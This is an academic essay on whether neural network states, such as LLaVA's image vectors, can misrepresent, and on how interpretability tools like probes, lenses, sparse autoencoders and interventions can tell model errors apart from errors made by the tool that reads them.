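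Sutter and colleagues also trained translations for small language models. In one example sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The researchers tested a program that checks the order in which the names appear, and found translations that matched it perfectly on new examples, even for models with random weights that could not do the task. An interpreter who used such a translation could credit a network with keeping track of the names before it had learned anything.

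These translations were themselves neural networks, so they may well have done much of the computation. Sutter and colleagues say that this problem does not arise if we allow only linear translations. In the largest model they tested, linear translations came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. But there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation to allow.

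Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted interpretations of networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the computation alone. On average, each part had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. Preferring the simplest interpretation did not narrow these to one. The number of interpretations rose with the size of the network, but it fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, up to about four.

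How much this matters depends on how the interpretations differ. Méloux and colleagues point out that two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An interpretationist could similarly accept several interpretations of LLaVA and call a state false only if it is false on all of them. LLaVA uses the same weights to name animals, count them and read signs, which may rule out many interpretations that would fit a network with a single task. Geiger and colleagues recommend judging such questions by generalisation and prediction, so a good interpretation of H should let us predict what the model will do with a horse in a living room. But two interpretations could pass this test and still differ on whether the mistake is in H or in the step after it. An interpretationist would then have to say that there is no fact about whether H is false.

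### Content as whatever a readout recovers

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define what a state represents by what can be recovered from it, whatever caused it. They start with a readout, π, which is any procedure that turns a state into a signal, such as a label or a picture. They also choose a reference, π̄, which gives the true signal for each input. For a state h that an input x has caused,

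h represents s if π(h) = s

h misrepresents if π(h) ≠ π̄(x)

If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the report is the readout and the true category is the reference. The person's brain state then misrepresents the rope as a snake. To exclude trivial cases, Onoo and colleagues require that the readout give the right signal for at least two inputs whose true signals differ.

In their experiments, the readout was a search for a picture that would produce a given state. They took states from several vision networks, including CLIP, and added random noise before searching. In the lower layers of an image classifier called VGG19, they could recover the original picture almost exactly even when the noisy state's correlation with the original state was only 0.3. By their definition, a large region of states therefore represents a single picture. These results show that the information survives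 a lot of noise, but they don't show that the network uses it, because the network does not perform the search.

The definition does not settle whether an error lies in the state or in the readout. Suppose LLaVA answers "A cow" when shown the horse. If the readout is the model's own answer, the state misrepresents the horse. But a search for a matching picture may recover the photograph of the horse, and with that readout the same state is accurate. A bad readout can even create errors. A probe that recognised lamps and plates but swapped horses and cows would meet Onoo and colleagues' requirement, so every good horse state would count as a misrepresentation, even though the probe was at fault.

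The choice of reference matters too. Onoo and colleagues discuss someone who dreams of a dog, where the readout is "dog" and the reference is "no stimulus". These differ, so the dream fits their definition of misrepresentation, yet they say it is not strictly a misrepresentation.

We would need a reason to prefer one readout of a state before we could attribute an error to the network. The best candidate for that reason is how the network's later layers use the state. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists often use only decoders that the brain could also implement, because they want to know what a state might represent for the brain itself.

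### When nobody is reading

The main objection to the view is that internal states have effects whether or not anyone interprets them. When Neo and colleagues replaced the vectors for the part of an image showing an object, LLaVA usually stopped mentioning the object. The later layers had been using those vectors without anyone having to decode them, so the vectors seem to have already had content. Tree rings are different because nothing in a tree counts them, so the tree would grow the same way if people had never learned to count them.

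The best reply is that a state can have an effect without having content. A key opens a lock because of its shape, not because it represents anything to the lock. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have known for decades which brain area controls how frogs catch prey, but still disagree over what the activity there represents, in frogs and in toads. A stroke could also change how a frog catches prey without representing anything. Similarly, LLaVA's later layers may respond to numbers that we describe as "horse" for our own convenience.

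The reply is weaker when the effect fits a particular content. Chalmers considers the interventions on Othello-GPT better evidence than decoding alone, because the model's moves changed to fit the altered board. A stroke would be very unlikely to have such a specific effect. If changing H to the cow pattern made LLaVA answer "A cow" and mention milking, "barn door" would be a bad interpretation of H, whoever proposed it.

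Several good interpretations may still remain. Friedman and Duede point out that probes for Othello give very different results depending on whether researchers label the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". They also worry that a probe for truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, since both labels would fit most of the same sentences. Similarly, "horse" and "large, dark, four-legged shape" would predict much the same effects of H in most pictures. Unless H's function in training settles which is right, the interpreter has to choose between them, and that choice decides whether H is false when the picture shows a cow at dusk.

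## Whether an internal state says anything as complete as a claim

The two meanings an interpreter might give H, "horse" and "large, dark, four-legged shape", are phrases, not sentences. The word "horse" on its own is neither true nor false, whereas "There is a horse here" is one or the other. Whether an active pattern like H is more like the word or the sentence matters more to some views than to others. The view that internal states are reports requires them to be something like sentences, because testimony puts forward a complete claim. For Travis, there is no complete claim until someone judges. Burge's view doesn't require anything as complete as a sentence, and an interpreter who supplies the content can also supply the missing words.

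### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes two aims of interpretability research. Conceptual interpretability looks for the concepts active in a network, such as *cat* or *election*. Propositional interpretability looks for propositions, which are the contents of complete claims, and for the network's attitudes towards them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the proposition still wouldn't show whether the network treats it as a fact, a goal, or an assumption made for the sake of argument.

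The most popular tools mainly find concepts. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a short list of active features from a very large inventory. Templeton and colleagues found the Golden Gate Bridge feature by using one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers thinks some features may stand for whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but that there cannot be a feature for every proposition. A network that represents many facts would have to represent most of them by combining parts. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question whether models do this, and how.

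Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that partly answers this question for text-only models. It uses one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match the names to the countries. The third probe works because vectors that belong together share values in a particular part of the activation space. The method outputs a list of claims, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

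A claim about an image, such as "There is a red cube on the left", needs a subject (the cube), a property (red), and something that links the two, so that the red belongs to the cube. It also concerns a place (the left) and a time (the moment the picture shows). Whoever makes the claim takes it to be true, rather than just imagining it or asking about it.

A feature may come closer to a claim than a word does, because it can be active or inactive. A smoke alarm has no grammar, but when it sounds, it indicates that there is smoke here now. If a "red" feature's function is to be active when something in the picture is red, its activity could similarly mean "Something here is red", and would be mistaken if nothing was. But if the picture contains two objects, the feature's activity alone doesn't indicate which one is red.

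### A red cube beside a blue ball

Suppose a network's features for red, blue, cube and ball are all active when it sees a picture of a red cube beside a blue ball. The same four would be active for a blue cube beside a red ball. If we read them as four simple claims, all four are correct for both pictures. A state made up of only these features could not swap the colours, because it would not represent which colour belongs to which shape. If the model then answered "a blue cube" for the first picture, the mistake would have to come from a later step. So whether networks link properties to objects affects which errors their states can contain.

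Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how far a network has solved it. They define the binding information in a state Z as

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O lists which objects are present, H(O) is the uncertainty about that list before we look at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their test pictures each contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from six colours and six shapes. The uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits. Knowing exactly which colours and shapes were present would remove only 7.0 of these, so about 33 bits concerned how the colours and shapes went together.

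Huang and colleagues trained probes on DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder that learned from images without captions. It produces a vector for each patch and one extra vector that summarises the picture. The best probe recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the summary vector, while a probe on all the patch vectors recovered 92.2%. This is encouraging for vision-language models, which usually pass on the patch vectors. But the result depended heavily on the probe. A linear probe on the summary vector recovered less than 1% of the information about how features combined. Huang and colleagues also caution that their probes measure what can be decoded, which the network may not use.

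CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's encoder, shows why that caution matters. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP matched pictures of two objects to the correct caption or to one with the colours swapped. On pictures of simple shapes it was correct 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet linear probes trained on CLIP's vector for the whole image correctly identified the colour of a given object 96% of the time, even for combinations of colour and shape absent from the probes' training.

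Koishigarina and colleagues compare the 96% with a chance level of 12%, since there were eight colours. This overstates the result, because a probe could be right about half the time using a state that recorded only which two colours were present. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained an encoder to register colours and shapes without linking them, and the 66% that probes reached on it is a better baseline. The difference is still large, which suggests that CLIP's state for a red cube and a blue ball differs systematically from its state for a blue cube and a red ball.

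It is harder to say whether the state *represents* the cube as red. Koishigarina and colleagues raised accuracy on captions to 95% by applying a single learned matrix to CLIP's text vectors, so the information was there, but CLIP's own comparison of pictures with captions made little use of it. They suggest that CLIP's training did not reward using it, since matching a picture to its caption rarely depends on which colour goes with which object. On a theory that derives content from function, the link between "red" and "cube" might then be a by-product of training, as a tree's rings are a by-product of its growth. The case for representation would be stronger for a vision-language model whose later layers had learned to rely on the link.

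### Which patches belong together

A claim also needs a subject, such as an object, but a vision encoder starts with patches of an image. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether encoders represent that two patches belong to the same object. Vision transformers, the type of network that CLIP and DINOv2 use, have no component designed for this. Li and colleagues trained a probe to judge whether two patches from a photograph belonged to the same object, using the patches' vectors. The probe was right 90.2% of the time for DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It reached 82.9% for CLIP, but only 76.3% for an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images. The ability therefore seems to depend on the training as well as the design.

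Another test used a picture containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe increasingly separated the individual vehicles, but in later layers it grouped all the red cars together. A state from the middle of the network might therefore be about a particular car, while one from near the end might be about cars in general.

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues shuffled among an image's patches the part of each vector that their probe relied on. A standard score for how well another network could outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. This suggests the signal is useful, but Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that binding causes better performance, and they assume the probe cleanly separates the binding signal from everything else in the vector.

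The signal is also weaker than you would expect from the overall accuracy. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that probes correctly grouped 97.5% of pairs of patches from the same object when the object was very small, but only 61.6% when it covered 64 patches or more. The distance between patches explains most of this drop. Among objects of similar size, the probability of grouping two patches fell with the distance between them, then levelled off. Probes were also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds.

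The horse in the LLaVA example covers about sixty patches. Singal found a similar decline with distance in CLIP. If CLIP behaves in the same way, its states may link the horse's shoulder to its neck much more firmly than to its tail, and they could partly merge two horses standing together. The states may therefore be closer to indicating that there is a horse somewhere in an area than to picking out a particular horse.

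### Finding the property by its place

In a vision-language model, the language model can do some of the linking itself. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how Qwen2-VL-7B completes a caption that leaves out one of the objects in a picture. When the model was about to name the missing object, its middle layers mainly reflected the object's location, and only later layers reflected its colour and shape. The model seemed to work out the location first and then use it to look up the object's colour and shape.

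They tested this on pictures with four objects, asking the model for the colour of one of the shapes. In the layers that perform the lookup, they swapped the position signals of two objects without changing the picture. The swap was between 93% and 99% effective at making the model give the other object's colour. The position signal thus functions partly like the phrase "the one on the left", which refers to whatever object is there. This is better evidence for a link between subject and property than decoding alone, because changing the link changed the answer in the expected way.

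The mechanism works less well when objects share colours and shapes. With sixteen objects in a grid, accuracy was 79% when the objects were distinctive and 59% when they overlapped in their features. The position signals were weaker when features overlapped, and replacing them with stronger ones recovered about half of the difference in accuracy.

There may be no single vector that contains the claim "The cube on the left is red". Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found in several models that information about the arrangement of objects comes mainly from the vision encoder and extends into the background. They trained probes to tell from an object's own patches whether it came first, second or third in a row, and the same probes gave orderly results on empty patches near the object. When Cui and colleagues strengthened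 this information across the whole image, they corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about natural photographs. A vector at a background patch can therefore carry information about where the cube is, so we cannot assume that a vector is about the patch it sits over. If anything here is accurate or inaccurate about the cube, it may be the whole array of vectors.

These links often fail in practice. For *InstaBind-Lite* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues collected photographs of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and asked models about the objects' colours and positions. On average, five open models gave an answer that belonged to another object in the row for 19.84% of the questions, and two commercial models did so for 7.55%. The figure for LLaVA-1.5 was 34%. About 81% of the identifiable mix-ups involved a neighbouring object, but picking a wrong object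 at random would hit a neighbour about 60% of the time, because most rows had only three objects.

This kind of mix-up could mean that the image vectors joined the wrong colour to a car, or that the language model looked up the wrong car. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the second explanation. In Qwen2.5-VL, objects that shared either a colour or a shape had partly similar vectors, and when the model searched for a green T, its attention tended to go to green Ls and red Ts. Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained the model to give the coordinates of each object in turn before answering. After this training, it attended less to the distractors and could handle arrangements unlike those it was trained on, while a version trained to answer directly could not. The training changed the model's weights, though, so it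 may have improved the image vectors as well as the search.

### Maps, pictures and "that brown body"

A network could link every colour to the right object and still might not represent anything with the structure of a sentence. But a representation can be inaccurate without that structure. A map has no subject or verb, yet it can be inaccurate, as can a portrait that gives someone the wrong eye colour. Chalmers allows for such cases, including a mouse's map-like representation of places. He counts the mouse as endorsing the content of this representation, which we might specify as a spatial structure or as the set of possible worlds that fit it.

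Burge compares a perceptual state with the noun phrase "that brown body", which falls between a map and a sentence. The phrase "that red cube" picks something out and joins the colour to the shape. It lacks only the assertion made by the sentence "That cube is red." We can still assess the phrase against the scene. It fits if the thing it picks out is a red cube. If the thing is a blue cube, the phrase fits its shape but not its colour.

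This fits the experimental findings. Position signals help to pick out an object, and the features at that position characterise it. It also shows that the four separate features lacked a way of joining "red" to "cube", which does not require a verb or a sentence.

Some claims seem to need more than a map or a noun phrase. "There is no horse in the field" and "Either the cube or the ball is red" are easy to put into words but hard to draw. A picture of an empty field shows a field without a horse, but it also shows a field without a tractor. An inactive horse feature is ambiguous in the same way, since it could represent that there is no horse or simply fail to represent one. If training has given the feature the function of being active whenever there is a horse, we can count its inactivity as an error when a horse is present, but that wouldn't make the inactivity a denial that there is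 a horse.

### Taking something to be so

Experiments on binding provide little evidence about stance, the difference between believing that the cube is red and hoping that it is. Chalmers notes that current methods are poorly suited to telling attitudes apart. Probes can detect something like beliefs, but it is unclear how to extend them to goals or probabilities, and published work with sparse autoencoders has not clearly found attitudes either.

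In LLaVA, the image vectors are the same whether the user writes "What colour is the cube?" or "Imagine that the cube is blue." If the model distinguishes between taking the cube to be blue and imagining that it is, the difference must arise at later positions. Researchers could compare the states at those positions when the picture shows a blue cube and when the user only asks the model to imagine one. They could then swap the parts that differ and test whether the model treats the imagined colour as the real one.

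Image vectors seem able to be accurate or inaccurate without a separate stance, just as a thermometer's reading can, because their function is to fit the picture. But we describe people as taking something to be so partly because they could have merely imagined it or wondered about it. If an encoder's states only ever play one role, calling that role "taking as so" adds nothing to what we already know from their function.

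### "True" and "accurate"

If we follow Chalmers and treat a map's content as a set of possible worlds, we can call the map true when the actual world is in the set and false otherwise. This usage is acceptable but crude, because a map of the right town with one misplaced bridge and a map of a different town would both be false. Accuracy comes in degrees, and a map can be accurate in some respects and not others. A researcher trying to explain the model's answer will usually want to know in which respects a state is inaccurate.

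Truth and falsity apply more naturally to the sentences people derive from a state than to the state itself. Suppose a probe outputs "The cube is red" when the picture shows a blue cube. The sentence is false, but the probe's designer chose the sentence's grammar, and the vectors may have been no more like a sentence than a map is. Calling the state false is then shorthand for saying that it is inaccurate in a way the sentence captures.

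The states that a language model computes at word positions are better candidates for being literally true or false than the vectors at image positions, which are more safely called "accurate" or "inaccurate". Feng and colleagues' probes could recover who lives where from the states at word positions, and these states can also reflect a user's request to suppose something or to deny it.

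## Whether an error belongs to the model or to the tool that reads it

Researchers use a tool to read what a state is about, and the tool can be wrong too. Suppose a readout gives "horse" when the picture shows a cow at dusk. The model may have misrepresented the cow, or the tool may have misread a state that represented the cow correctly. Or researchers may have labeled a pattern "horse" when it indicates any large, dark, four-legged shape. The readout is the same in each case, so we need further evidence to tell which error occurred.

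### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, researchers run a network on pictures whose contents they know and record the state *h* for each one. They then fit a matrix *W* so that

probabilities of the labels = softmax(*Wh*)

comes as close as possible to the true labels. Each row of *W* holds the weights for one label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The researchers then test the probe on pictures they left out of the training.

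Harding (2023) explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a probe's low error guarantees that the states carry a certain amount of information about a property. This is because the probe's expected error, on the usual measure, cannot be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once we know the state. A high error doesn't show that the information is missing, since a better probe might find it. The guarantee applies only to the states for many pictures taken together. Harding points out that a single state is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, so we can't say what the state for one picture of a cow at dusk indicates until we have chosen a decoder.

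A very flexible probe may also learn to recognise horses itself, from states that contain little more than pixel values. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it can learn those too, it can memorise, and its success with the real labels is weaker evidence that the network's states represent horses.

A probe's mistake about the cow doesn't show whether the probe or the network is at fault, but training more probes helps. If ten probes trained on different pictures all give "horse", the result is probably not an accident of one probe. If a probe trained on many cows at dusk can separate them from horses, the state carries a distinction that the first probe missed, though the network may not use it. More probes help less when the labels don't fit what the state represents, because researchers choose the labels in advance. For example,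 a probe with only the labels "horse" and "cow" can't return "large, dark, four-legged shape".

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Lenses take their labels from the model's own vocabulary. At its last layer, a language model rescales its state and multiplies it by a matrix, *W*ᵤ, which has one row for each word or piece of a word. This gives every word a score. The logit lens does the same to a state from an earlier layer:

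logit lens = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*))

The introductory article *J-Space* (2026) describes the lens as a test of which word the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. It tries the lens on a 34-layer version of Gemma 3, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers gave words like "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

The model may have worked out only then that the animal was a spider. But the earlier states may also have contained this information in a form that *W*ᵤ doesn't fit, because later layers change how the network encodes things. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. They calculate how a small change to the state at layer ℓ and position *t* would change the final state at the same position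 or a later one, *t*′. They then average these effects over positions and a thousand texts:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Jacobian lens = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ℓ *h*))

The Jacobian lens averages across contexts because a state can push the model towards a word for reasons specific to one context. The average is meant to show what the state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. On the spider text, the lens gave "spiders" at layer 21, five layers before the logit lens gave anything similar.

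*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that a word's rank under this lens depends on the product of the state and a single direction for that word. A linear probe scores a label in the same way, using a row of *W*, but its weights come from labelled examples, while the lens's weights come from the network's own later layers. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), the direction for a word is the one in which a small change to the state raises the word's score fastest, on average. A result of "horse" from the lens therefore gives some information about how the network tends to use the state, unlike an ordinary probe's result.

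The two lenses can give different readings of the same states. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a small adapter between them. The model was then given a photograph of a dog on grass. Under the logit lens, "grass" scored higher than "dog" at the dog's positions in the early layers, and "dog" began to score higher only in the middle layers. Under the Jacobian lens, "dog" scored higher there from layer 12 of 78, while "grass" still scored higher at the grass positions. A linear probe could also separate the object from its background using the adapter's output alone, with a score of 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The language model's layers added at most 0.03 to that score.

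The error was probably in the logit lens, which on its own might have led someone to conclude that the model at first mistook the dog for grass. The probe's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because separating an object from its background doesn't require recognising a dog. The Jacobian lens supports the stronger claim that the model recognised a dog, but comparing only "dog" with "grass" cannot show that the state distinguished a dog from a wolf.

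The Jacobian lens introduces errors of its own. It replaces the remaining layers with one linear step, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses how far nonlinear effects can move the result away from the best linear readout. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens gives noisy results in roughly the first third of a model. It also has directions only for single vocabulary entries. A state that indicated a large, dark, four-legged shape would have to come out as "horse", "cow" or another available word, so the lens can produce a wrong label even when it measures the state's effects correctly.

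Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the Jacobian lens to vision encoders by tracing the effect of each encoder layer through the connecting network and the whole language model. At first, the lens ranked the same uninformative words near the top for different pictures, with the name of the object far below them. Huang and Wang assumed that the states shared a large common component, so they subtracted the average state for a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens. This is sensible, but the result then describes how a picture differs from those photographs. If the set happened to contain many cows, "cow" might rank lower for a picture of a cow even if the model had made no error.

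### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has no labels at all when it is learning. In the version that Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, use, it approximates a state *x* as a sum of directions:

*x* ≈ *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is the direction for one feature, each *f*(*x*) is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

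‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*(*x*)‖₁

where *x̂* is the approximation. The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active for each state. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and name it after what those inputs have in common.

The penalty on activity can distort the features. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a feature that is active for 95% of words beginning with S but inactive for the rest, for no apparent reason. This is called absorption, and *A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced it in an artificial setting where the true features were known. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder learned a version of the general feature that was inactive whenever the specific one was active. The paper also proves that this lowers the autoencoder's loss. In a vision model, an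 "animal" feature might be inactive for horses because a "horse" feature also represents that a horse is an animal. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had failed to register an animal.

Absorption explains missing activity better than it explains why a "horse" feature responds to a cow. A more likely cause of that response is the kind of composite feature described in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which combines things that often occur together. If most horses in the training pictures stood in fields, one feature might cover both the horse and the field, and a cow in a field could partly activate it.

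There may be no single correct set of features for the autoencoder to find. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers get broader or narrower features depending on their settings, and that this is a problem only if a network has one true decomposition. Different decompositions might suit different purposes, just as a biologist may study a cell or an organ. An autoencoder can still misread a network in a more limited sense. If its "animal" feature does not activate for a horse, but the later layers process the horse as an animal, the autoencoder misrepresents what the network is doing. The autoencoder alone cannot reveal this error, because its training does not take the later layers into account.

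### Interventions

An intervention changes a state while the model is running. Researchers can remove information, add a feature's direction, or replace the state with one from a different input (activation patching). Gurnee and colleagues also swap how strongly a state points along the directions for two words and leave the rest of the state unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. This would be very hard to explain if the "spider" reading were only an artifact of the lens.

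Failed interventions are harder to interpret. In *J-Space*, researchers swapped one concept for another, such as "France" for "China", as the model answered questions about capitals, languages or continents. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. In another experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The model apparently holds the information in more than one form. Someone who had tested only the continuation might have concluded that the lens had misread the state.

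Successful interventions can mislead too, since a strong enough push towards "cow" might produce that answer for almost any picture. Harding suggests comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. She also notes that patching assumes the copied state is right. If researchers copy the network's state when it processes a picture of a well-lit cow, they must already have reason to think that state does not misrepresent the cow.

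Suppose the model answers "A horse" for the cow at dusk, and patching in the state from a well-lit cow changes the answer to "A cow", while random changes do not. Then the original state was leading the later layers towards "horse", so the readout was probably not a misreading. But the state could still indicate a large, dark, four-legged shape, which later layers turn into the word "horse". Researchers need to vary the pictures to test which label fits. If the pattern also appears for a pale foal lying in the sun, but not for a black table, "horse" is the better label.

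### Harding's three requirements

Harding combines probes and interventions into a general test. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and it could in principle misrepresent the property. She presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory, since philosophers with different accounts of representation will specify them differently.

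A successful probe shows that a network's internal state contains information about a property. To show that the network uses this information, researchers make what Harding calls an "ablate" intervention. It changes the state so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give roughly the same results. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse.

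To test for misrepresentation, researchers make a "correct" intervention, which changes the state so that the probes' results move towards the true label, and again leaves other properties alone. If the state was misrepresenting the property, the model's output should improve. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to label the sentence grammatical.

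The tests refer to several probes because nobody knows how the later layers decode a state. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for that decoding and requires an intervention to have the right effect on every plausible probe. Which probes are plausible depends on the network. If the later layers could only respond to a state linearly, for example, the probes should be linear too. She leaves open which probes qualify, and an experiment can only try some of them.

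Her tests distinguish misrepresentation from the absence of representation. If a model's states carry no information about animals, misrepresentation can't be the cause of its wrong answer about the cow. The tests also help identify cases where a probe misreads the model. If one probe gives "horse" for the cow but the other plausible probes give "cow", the first probe is probably at fault.

However, the test for misrepresentation counts too many states as misrepresentations. Suppose the probes already give "cow" a probability of 90%, and the model answers "A horse" only because the user has mentioned a saddle. An intervention that raises the probability to 99% might change the answer to "A cow". By Harding's definition, the original state misrepresented the animal, although it strongly favoured the right label. She allows representation to come in degrees, so she could call this a slight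 misrepresentation, but the main fault was in how the model weighed the picture against the mention of a saddle. Researchers could avoid the problem by also requiring that the probes favour a wrong label before the intervention.

The label may remain uncertain even with this change. Two properties can be so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention affects one without the other. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which of them the state represents. This might be the case for H if every horse in the training pictures was large and dark.

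Others doubt that Harding's third requirement is needed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for the paper's purpose of identifying beliefs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for whether something is a representation can leave misrepresentation out. That may be right for deciding whether a state represents anything, but deciding whether the state can be wrong still takes the third requirement or something like it.

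### A network that nearly follows a simple algorithm

In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues, including Harding, apply causal abstraction, their test of whether a network runs a program, to misrepresentation. In their main example, a child or a network sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces. The task is to say whether the pairs are alike in this respect: both contain matching items, or neither does. A simple algorithm for this is

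*B*₁ = whether the shapes match

*B*₂ = whether the faces match

answer = whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same

Suppose a network follows this algorithm almost perfectly. But for one pair of faces that don't match, it enters the state it normally enters for matching faces, and then gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the state misrepresents the faces as matching, and that this helps explain the wrong answer.

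However, a slightly different algorithm, in which *B*₂ also counts the odd pair of faces as a match, fits the network exactly. Under this algorithm the state is correct, so the disjunction problem arises again, this time for whole algorithms. Geiger and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the simpler, original algorithm. A larger system may treat the odd response as an error and correct it, so that the network moves towards the simpler algorithm over time. Simpler algorithms may also better predict what a network will do in new cases. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a state of this kind can misrepresent only if we can sometimes prefer a description that fits the network less exactly.

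This works well for isolated exceptions, because adding one odd pair of faces makes the algorithm longer and predicts nothing else. It is harder to apply if a model confuses nearly all cows at dusk with horses. An algorithm that first checks for a large, dark, four-legged shape may be as simple as one that checks for a horse, and may predict the model's answers better. Simplicity would then favour the description on which the state is accurate. Correction over time doesn't help either if the model's weights no longer change, unless the larger system includes developers who will retrain it. The account is therefore clearest about rare errors, but the errors researchers most want to explain are often systematic.

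Comparing the translation from network to algorithm with the network's answers is a useful check on the tool. The translation could be wrong for one input even if the network is not. If the translation gives "the faces match" for two different faces, but the network still answers correctly and keeps doing so when the correct answer depends on those faces, we should suspect the translation first.

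### "Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp"

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a 2025 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen argue that most interpretability methods cannot handle misrepresentation because they rely on correlations. Suppose a network has a vector for horses that is sometimes wrongly active for cows at night. A researcher looking for something that is active if and only if there is a horse will miss this vector or decide that it stands for several things at once. Wentworth and Petersen suggest looking at what training optimised the vector to do, as theories of function recommend. Wentworth isn't sure this is the right solution, but says it at least addresses the problem.

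One reader replied that the error comes from the researcher's labels. If the labels only name real things, such as "horse", the vector will seem to make mistakes. If they include "looks like a horse at night", the vector is right about the cow. This resembles Reid's point that the senses were right about the counterfeit guinea's colour and stamp. But adding this label only moves the error to a later step, because a model that registers the look and then answers "A horse" has still made a mistake. The vector also can never be wrong if "looks like a horse" means "activates this vector", but it can be if the phrase means "would look like a horse to most people", for example when a brown sofa activates it.

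Another reply is that the model's later predictions set the standard for error. If someone is about to shine a torch on the animal, and the active vector leads the model to predict brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the vector may simply mean "horse or cow at night". If the model instead predicts a horse with high probability and the light reveals a cow, the model was wrong by its own standard. This standard has an advantage over theories of function because it does not depend on the model's history. A network whose weights matched LLaVA's by chance could make the same bad predictions.

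Researchers could try this with a vision-language model by asking whether the animal has an udder, or what it would look like in daylight. The answers would be informative, but they might depend on states other than the vector in question, or on the word "horse" if the model had already written it. Researchers would have to intervene on the vector to show that the answers depended on it. The proposal also explains one kind of error in terms of another, since an expectation of brown fur can be false only if it already has content. This is less of a problem for a network that predicts pixels, because we can compare its output directly with the next picture.

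A third reader, who works on sparse autoencoders, argued that mismeasurement must be distinguished from misrepresentation. If a "cat" feature is active for raccoons, the model's own cat detector may respond to raccoons, or the autoencoder's loss function may have distorted the feature. The reader added that even a faulty detector need not make the whole model wrong, because later layers may correct the error. Training selects for the performance of the whole network, and not always for that of each part. Someone else suggested that a network could recognise objects perfectly with components like "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", given enough of them in the right arrangement. No component would then have the job of indicating horses, so anyone who called one of them mistaken about a cow would have mislabelled it.

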